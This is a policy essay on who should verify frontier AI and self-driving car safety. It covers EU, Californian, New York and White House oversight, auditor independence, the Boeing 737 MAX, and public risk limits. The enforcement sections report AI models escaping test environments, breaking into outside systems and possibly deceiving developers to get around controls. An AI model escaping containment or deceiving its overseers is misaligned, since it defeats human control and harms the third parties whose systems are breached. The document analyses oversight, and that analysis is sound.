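Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Before release, they also send a report on the model and its risks, as the law firm BCLP explains. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified.

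CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it critical that companies define their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. But signatories may update their frameworks "as appropriate", so a company whose model is approaching a tier can still move the tier. It must record how and why it did so, which means that a company with a bad reason has to invent a more acceptable one in writing. The AI Office will see the change within days.

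Governments have no vote under this procedure. A company must describe in its framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead, and by what process, but it could apparently comply by explaining that outsiders have no influence.

### Enforcement in Brussels

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to supply information. This may prove the most useful power, because outside checks depend on records.

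The Commission has few people to read them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit, and for much higher pay to attract them. In their statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also explain that they wrote the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. A unit of 36 could probably keep up with five cooperative companies, but it might not keep up with 15 reluctant ones.

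The first test concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

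In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though they might be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, in which models escaped from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the break-ins. But Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

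The Act's wording supports the lawyers' argument where a company never meant to sell the model, as with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument about any model that was already on sale at the time of the test. It can also point out that the Code's signatories accepted that they should manage risk during development, although a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

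The exemption is meant to let laboratories experiment without filling in forms, which made sense when a failed experiment stayed in the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, Europe's outside checks start too late to cover the stage at which the worst known incidents happened.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from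 using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to tell an authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Under the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Nobody has reported any injury from the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

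California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the €600 million in the European example. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, $1 million is less than half an hour of revenue.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, but only if people can agree on what the company promised. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Such a law gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises, and Stelling and colleagues had already found plenty of vagueness in the 2025 frameworks. SB 53 would work better if it specified what a framework must settle, such as who can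 stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's text closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban, so the developer decides how much risk is reasonable.

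Neither state requires an outside audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, has a part on independent verification and whistleblowers. Duball notes that Congress remains at an impasse over AI legislation, which President Trump opposes.

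### The White House Accord

Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

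*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

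The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December. It will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post quotes this White House wording in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

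The Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one in December and still have no completed audit a year later. It also carries no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors arrive a month before the deadline for the companies' internal standards, so they may judge each company against a document it wrote after they arrived.

The Accord still has some advantages over the laws. It covers training, which Europe's research exemption may protect from scrutiny. It also went from signatures to deadlines in about two months, much faster than any of the laws. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. A fair test of the Accord will be whether the first serious problem an auditor finds gets fixed.

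The public may not hear about it if that happens. The administration already has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. It had still not published the framework on 9 September, when a coalition wrote to Trump to ask for its release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking tests a model must fail would help anyone trying to train a model to pass them. But the government could publish who conducts a review and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test.

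### What an outside examiner can see

An outside laboratory with only a copy of the pedestrian detector can feed it pictures and count the people it misses. It can't see whether some of those pictures were in the training data, which earlier versions failed, or how the company chose the one it submitted.

Examiners of frontier models face the same limits. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an examiner can only send the model questions and read the answers. With white-box access, the examiner can also retrain the model and inspect its internal activity, which helps reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. Outside-the-box access covers records such as the model's training data, the company's internal test results and its documents.

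Each kind of access helps answer different questions. An evaluator with black-box access might discover that a model can write working attack code, but would need the logs to find out whether it had already attacked someone. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of test records to find its four incidents. Finding out whether managers had ignored a warning would require emails and interviews. The Accord's auditors are supposed to judge whether a company's controls work, so they need access to the logs and staff at least as much as to the model.

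Companies have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. A stolen model could do great harm, every extra person with access adds a risk of leaks, and some internal records concern customers. Companies can handle most of these problems by having examiners work on company premises and computers, an arrangement that METR and three other organisations have agreed to at OpenAI.

The company can also limit what examiners publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. A company needs to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. But if it can also remove conclusions, readers can't tell whether a favorable report has had bad results cut from it, so an examiner's contract should list the permitted reasons for cuts.

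### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, the company hires its own auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company that wants an easy audit can look for an auditor likely to give one.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other people to repeat some of the measurements,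 and later added a bonus for accuracy.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Large accounting firms also have more reputation to lose than small environmental consultancies in Gujarat. Still, no one proposing that AI developers pick and pay their auditors has comparable evidence that this arrangement works.

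Frontier developers could adopt most of the Gujarat design quite cheaply. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the audited company could assign the auditors. Finding independent auditors would be harder, because few people outside the companies can examine a frontier model, and many of them used to work for one of the companies or hope to.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. An accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules that the company did not write. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only confirm that a company follows its own, even if that standard is weak. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, predate frontier models and were meant for narrower systems. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but a customer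 can learn very little from it about whether a particular model would attack a stranger's computer.

Somebody also has to decide who is competent to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

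Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which also calls for rules on the Accord's auditors, comes from inside the trade too. It argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both are probably right about the gap. But accreditation would also keep out competitors, including small research groups that may understand models better than any accounting firm. Rules that cost established auditors money, such as a ban on selling advice to the companies they audit, deserve at least as much attention. American law has restricted such sales by auditors of public companies since 2002, after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor slightly more for other services than for the audit.

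### Licensed verifiers

One proposal is for governments to license the checkers. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Clark and Hadfield suggested that a government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed firm, which would write detailed rules and inspect its clients. The government would supervise the firms and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the targets. (Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.)

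A licensed firm could pay better than a ministry and update its rules more often. It would also have a reason to be strict, because one careless client could put it out of business. The government would need to understand outcomes, which is easier than understanding neural networks.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that stalled, proposed something similar. The state would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The protection was meant to persuade developers to volunteer for certification, but it would also have weakened the claims of people injured by a certified developer's system.

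Credit rating agencies show how this arrangement can fail. American regulators officially recognised a few agencies, and the banks that issued securities chose which of them to pay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their highest ratings to large numbers of mortgage securities that later failed. Regulators could have withdrawn their recognition, but the failures became obvious only after the damage was done. Regulators would have the same problem with a verifier meant to prevent rare disasters, because its clients' record would look perfect until the first disaster. Licensing should work much better for pedestrian detectors, which fail often enough for regulators to count the failures.

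### The Boeing 737 MAX

The official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes provide the most detailed evidence of what happens when a manufacturer's own employees check its product. Boeing employees called authorised representatives examined parts of the design for the FAA, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

The House transportation committee's final report, written by its Democratic majority staff in 2020, called this "conflicted representation". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the automatic system pushed the nose down without cause, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test result and none told the FAA, though the rules did not clearly require them to. In a 2016 Boeing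 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing later made the system much more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the company had not given the FAA's certification engineers documents describing the change, although some FAA flight-test staff knew of it. A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on representatives.

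An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective and had contributed to American aviation's safety record. The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Defenders of delegation add that the people who know a system best will always work for its maker, which is also the main argument for letting AI developers decide.

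Congress kept delegation but changed it in a law of December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the people who act for it inside the company, protects them from interference by managers, and restricts the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. This seems the right response, because Boeing's representatives often had the necessary knowledge but lacked a clear duty to pass it on and had reason to fear for their careers if they did.

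The internal teams that AI companies promised to form by 31 December will be in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who acted for a public authority. Under the Accord, the teams report to a committee of their company's board. The companies could give team members a contractual right to take an unresolved warning directly to the outside auditor.

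## The view that the people exposed to the risk should set the limit

An outside examiner can confirm that a detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians, but whether 7% is tolerable is a question of value, not a technical one. Some people think those the car might hit should decide, since an engineer has no better claim than a cyclist to say how many failures are worth accepting in return for cheaper taxis or fewer drunk drivers. Medicine already separates the two questions. A surgeon explains the odds, and the patient decides whether to have the operation.

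Everyone on a road has to live with the same limit, whereas each patient can accept or refuse an operation. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies the strictest version of this view, in which every stakeholder must find a system acceptable. In one example, one person wants the first of two options used at least 60% of the time and another wants the same for the second, so no mixture can satisfy both. In another example, with three options, somebody rejects each option on its own, but all three people accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%. The residents of a large city are very unlikely to agree unanimously on a limit for missed pedestrians, so in practice this view relies on surveys, public deliberation or elected representatives.

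### Watching people and asking them

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the limit from statistics on existing activities, without asking anyone. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at roughly the balance of risk and benefit it wanted. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. For activities people choose, such as skiing, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent. For those they don't choose, such as living with electric power, he used what the activity added to their income.

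Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous. People seemed to use the death rate from disease, about one per million hours of life, as a yardstick for other risks.

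Pedestrians don't choose the risk from a passing car's detector, so Starr's first result suggests a strict limit. But the method treats putting up with a risk as accepting it. Someone who walks to work beside a fast road may have no other route and may not know how dangerous the road is.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. They then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. If an item scored 100 and a participant said it should be five times safer, its acceptable level would be 20.

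Participants generally thought that current risks were too high. The risks they perceived were also only weakly related to the benefits they perceived, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. After the adjustment, however, they accepted more risk from more beneficial activities. Nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people run it voluntarily, understand it and can control it, helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Most of these characteristics count against a driverless car from a pedestrian's point of view.

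Members of one civic organisation can't speak for a whole country, but the method showed that ordinary people can give usable answers.

### Fixing the limit before the test

Somebody with authority has to adopt the number a survey produces before engineers can test against it. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that somebody outside the company must do this. In their proposal, a competent authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

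On this view, test results alone cannot determine δ, the highest acceptable failure rate. A detector that fails on one picture in 10,000 passes if δ is one in 1,000 but fails if δ is one in 100,000. Levy and Perl say that nobody can infer δ from a system's behaviour or its training data, and that the authority cannot delegate the choice to the developer. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates for the sake of mobility. In their view, a certificate is only as meaningful as its threshold, which must come from a public process that can be defended to the people affected.

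The argument that a test needs a limit is right, but it doesn't show who should choose that limit. A carmaker could set it, as SMIRK's makers did. The reason to exclude the carmaker is its conflict of interest, but a regulator would avoid that conflict even if it consulted no one. Levy and Perl leave open how the limit should be chosen. In their example of an automatic braking system, they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

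The tests in the second stage start from pictures that the detector gets right. Testers alter each one many times, for example by simulating glare or a scratched lens, and estimate how often an alteration causes a mistake. They average the results over many pictures and add a margin, t, for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the rule behind the earlier bound on a model's true miss rate. At 99% confidence, the number of pictures needed is

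n = ln 100 / 2t².

A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 pictures, while a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion, more than anyone could collect. If the public chose a limit that strict, this method could not show that any detector met it. The people who set the limit therefore need engineers to tell them what a test can establish, even if the engineers have no vote.

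### How Britain is choosing its standard

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use British roads. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. People dispute what "careful and competent" means.

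The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three possible standards. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended that the minister publish a standard. Since the disagreement was about values, it was sensible to leave the decision to a government that voters can remove, rather than to law commissioners, whom they can't.

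The Act allowed the minister to require more than careful and competent driving, but the draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, sets no higher standard. The department says that nobody has defined one, and that it would add to the international requirements and delay the safety benefits.

Under the draft's ten principles, vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards, adapt to weather, behave predictably, deal safely with emergency services and stay within the conditions they were designed for. They should suit British roads and take particular care around the people most at risk. They should also improve safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

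None of the principles sets a numerical target. A respondent to an earlier call for evidence and a participant in the public workshops had suggested one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle met it. Britain has done half of what Levy and Perl want, because the standard comes from outside the developer but is too loose for a statistical pass or fail.

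Parliament set the minimum, and it will be asked to approve the final safety principles in 2027, according to Lightwood's (2026) ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Vehicle Certification Agency will take the principles into account when it authorises vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The minister must then report every year on how the vehicles perform.

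The people exposed to the risk can respond to consultations, but few of them do. The 2025 call for evidence received 80 responses, according to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Of these, 65 came from organisations, including nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers, and 11 safety and road-user groups. Only 15 came from individuals, and none came from disability groups.

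### What 84 people asked for

The Department for Transport paid for workshops between December 2025 and March 2026 to hear from people who don't answer consultations. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes them. Researchers recruited 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and a group of villages in Norfolk, and held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each place. Participants discussed road safety, watched a video, questioned an expert and heard an explanation of the proposed standard. They then judged how a careful and competent driver would have behaved in various incidents, and sorted kinds of evidence by how convincing they found each one.

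No participant wanted companies to set the standard or "mark their own homework". They saw setting it as the government's job, and wanted an independent body to check that vehicles met it. When asked afterwards which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results. Many said they distrusted information from manufacturers. Participants also wanted the standard to describe concrete behaviour, and expected somebody to keep checking after the cars were on the road, in case companies let their standards slip.

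Participants accepted the standard only once it was clear that it meant better-than-average driving. Some wanted a higher standard, including a rural non-driver who said the cars had "got to be the best". But some non-drivers in Leicester thought it fair to give the cars the same leniency that human drivers get.

Drivers and non-drivers also understood the same words differently. Most of the drivers thought most people already drove carefully and competently. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and they described feeling unsafe near traffic. A limit that sounds strict to a driver can therefore sound much weaker to a non-driver, which is a good reason to ask both groups.

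These results support only part of the view that the people exposed to the risk should set the limit. Participants wanted the government to set it on their behalf, under conditions they helped describe. Each participant also attended only one workshop, whereas in an earlier British exercise, Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, more than 150 people in five places each attended three workshops in late 2018.

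### Since the consultation closed

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response yet. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the next day, the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Members of the public at the workshops had asked for much the same.

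Commercial services have started before the principles are in place. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that cars from the British company Wayve carry Uber passengers under private hire licences, which require a human driver. Britain opened a separate permit route for driverless taxis in May, but by early September London's first service had not used it.

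Under that route, the national government issues the permit, but it needs the consent of the local transport authority, which in London is Transport for London. Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide but has set no date. The London Assembly Transport Committee, which published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* in October 2026, wants the government to give Transport for London the whole power. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, and he questioned the operators' safety claims. Those claims rest on studies in American cities, and the committee separately doubted that the results would hold in London.

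A local power to refuse gives the people exposed to the risk more influence than a consultation does, but it can also serve purposes other than limiting risk. The committee's concerns include congestion, wheelchair access and the livelihoods of private hire drivers. Those are legitimate concerns for a city, but if it refused in order to protect drivers' jobs, nobody would learn from the refusal how much risk Londoners will accept.

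### How much safer people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. By comparing the levels that equal shares of respondents accepted, they estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it would have to be about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk.

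Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) also found, in three studies with 4,566 participants, that people would hesitate to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high standards. They traced this demand to two biases, both of which proved hard to change. People are less willing to rely on an algorithm than on a person, and most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that beats the average driver doesn't seem like an improvement to them.

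British respondents seem less demanding. According to DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, only 3.7% were willing to use a self-driving car slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one, and about three-quarters for a much safer one. On these figures, most people would not use a car that only just met the standard in Britain's draft.

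The three studies measured different things, which probably explains part of the gap between "slightly safer" and "a hundred times". Asking people whether they would ride in a car treats them as customers, who can take the bus instead. Pedestrians have no such alternative, and they may object to a car that its passengers are happy with, or welcome one that they would never ride in. Anyone who wants the people exposed to the risk to set the limit needs to ask them what they will accept on their street as well as what they would buy.

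### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The people exposed to frontier models are much harder to identify. A self-driving taxi endangers people in the city where it operates, who share a government, but a model that can break into computers endangers people in every country, including many who have never used it. The companies and customers whose systems OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during tests had no say in how those tests were run.

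*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. On scales from 1 to 5, they judged how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

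Users and other affected people received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, while developers of general-purpose models typically received 3 or 4. For responsibility, developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for most risks, and affected people only 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a moral hazard, because the companies that can reduce the risks don't bear most of the harm and face competitors who may not slow down.

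This supports the case against letting developers set the limit, but the study didn't cover who should set it instead. Its measure of responsibility combined who ought to act, who was able to and who was causing the harm, so affected people may have scored low only because they can't retrain a model. One expert warned that making them responsible would misplace accountability. But they could have a say over the limit without that responsibility, just as a patient can choose whether to have an operation without being responsible for performing it.

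About 79% of the panel's members came from Europe or North America, and specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The panel also judged the public's exposure without consulting the public.

### Answers that change with the question

Critics object that public demands depend too heavily on how the choice is presented. The British workshops are good evidence for this. In a survey beforehand, 37.9% of respondents called the careful and competent standard reasonable, and afterwards 72.6% did. One reason was a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, and the researchers concluded that the explanation may have won support that the words alone had not. The government also has an interest in that comparison. The Department for Transport makes it in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026),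 telling readers that the bar is high.

Most of the change came from people making up their minds. The share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, while the share who said no fell only from 17.2% to 10.7%. People who learn what a term means and then form an opinion have not necessarily been manipulated. Experts' judgements can be unreliable too, as the low agreement among the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* showed.

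The objection does show that whoever designs a workshop can influence its result. Organisers could test several explanations on different groups, publish all the results, and invite experts who disagree. If the participants had also heard Tumlin's doubts about the operators' claims, fewer of them might have been reassured.

### Strict demands and lost lives

A more serious objection is that strict demands may kill people. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance and self-driving cars would cause 50. A rule that the cars must be five times as safe would allow only 20, so it would keep them off the road and cost 50 lives each time people drove that distance instead. (How many lives such delays would really cost is a matter for models that people dispute.)

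Part of the reply is that average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. If the 50 deaths included more cyclists than before, cyclists could reasonably object even though the total had halved. The draft British principles address this by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. Safer cars also save few lives if people refuse to ride in them, and a higher standard might make more people willing to ride.

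Neither reply justifies every strict demand. If a car is safer for every group and people reject it only because they overrate their own driving, the limit they want will lead to deaths for no good reason. A government should tell them so, and give them an estimate of the deaths that each possible limit would cause or prevent. If people still prefer the strict limit, the government would have to decide how much weight to give that preference.

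### Consultations that change nothing

People may also be consulted after the decision has been made. The Act had fixed the minimum standard before the workshops began, and the draft set the standard at the lowest level the Act allows, although a number of respondents to the call for evidence thought that level too low. The trade body techUK believes the fundamental purpose of the principles should be to reassure the public that the technology is safe and under strong oversight. If that were their only purpose, a consultation would do little more than promote the technology.

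The British process has had some effect, though it's hard to say how much. The workshop researchers recommended basing the principles on behaviour because participants described good driving in those terms, and the draft does so. But respondents to the call for evidence had described it the same way, and driving examiners were already developing a similar test for automated vehicles, so the department might have chosen this approach anyway. The department did at least publish its reasons for rejecting a numerical target and a higher standard, so members of Parliament can challenge those reasons when they receive the final text in 2027.

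## What counts as good enough: the competing yardsticks

A numerical target is one way to define how safe is safe enough, though British ministers rejected one for self-driving cars. Regulators and companies also compare a system with what it replaces or with a human, or weigh its risks against the cost of reducing them. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives a billion miles a year in a city of two million people. Over the long run, it causes an average of 5 deaths a year, where human drivers would have caused 12 over the same distance. In 3 of the 5, the car fails to recognise one of the city's 20,000 wheelchair users, a mistake human drivers rarely make. A software change costing £600,000 a year would prevent all 3 of these deaths.

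### Fixed numerical limits

A fixed numerical limit permits any system whose risk stays below a stated figure. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean about one in a billion per flight hour or less. EASA uses the same figure, and its guidance explains the reasoning. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Engineers then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

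1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure of 100 is arbitrary. For software, the authorities require more rigorous development the worse a failure would be. They don't ask for a failure probability, because software has no parts that wear out at a known rate.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, the taxis spend 40 million hours a year on the road. Their failure to detect wheelchair users kills 3 people a year, or 75 per billion hours, which is 75 times the aviation limit for a single failure. Human drivers would cause 300 deaths per billion hours through all their mistakes combined. A city that enforced the aviation limit only on the taxis would ban them and keep human drivers, who kill more people. The limit makes more sense for airliners, where one failure can kill hundreds.

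Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation looks at the yearly chance that accidents at a site will kill any one person outside it. It expects a new plant to keep this below 1 in 10,000. Its inspectors need not press for further improvements if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between these figures, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set the upper limit for the public at a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers, because society imposes the risk on the public for its own wider benefit.

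Under these bands, the result for the taxis depends on whose risk the regulator measures. Five deaths among two million people is 2.5 in a million, well inside the middle band. Three deaths among 20,000 wheelchair users is 1.5 in 10,000, which is over the upper limit, but a citywide average would hide this.

Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Because these limits apply to each reactor, the total risk grows with the number of reactors. With ten reactors at the core-damage limit, core damage would occur once every 1,000 years on average, and with a hundred, once a century.

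Fixed limits tend to appeal to people who want the same rule for every company or who distrust private bargaining between companies and inspectors. But a company just inside the limit has no reason to improve, even if improving would cost almost nothing.

### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP addresses that drawback by requiring the operator to keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a rockfall that killed a miner. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

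If the taxi regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the software change brings a benefit of £6 million a year for £600,000. The operator would have to adopt it even if the regulator gave cost and safety equal weight. The "grossly disproportionate" test is stricter. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that costs should exceed benefits by a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. By those factors, the taxi operator could refuse the change only if it cost more than £12 million, or more than £60 million if the regulator considered the risk to wheelchair users high. The change costs far less than either amount, so the fleet fails ALARP until the operator makes it.

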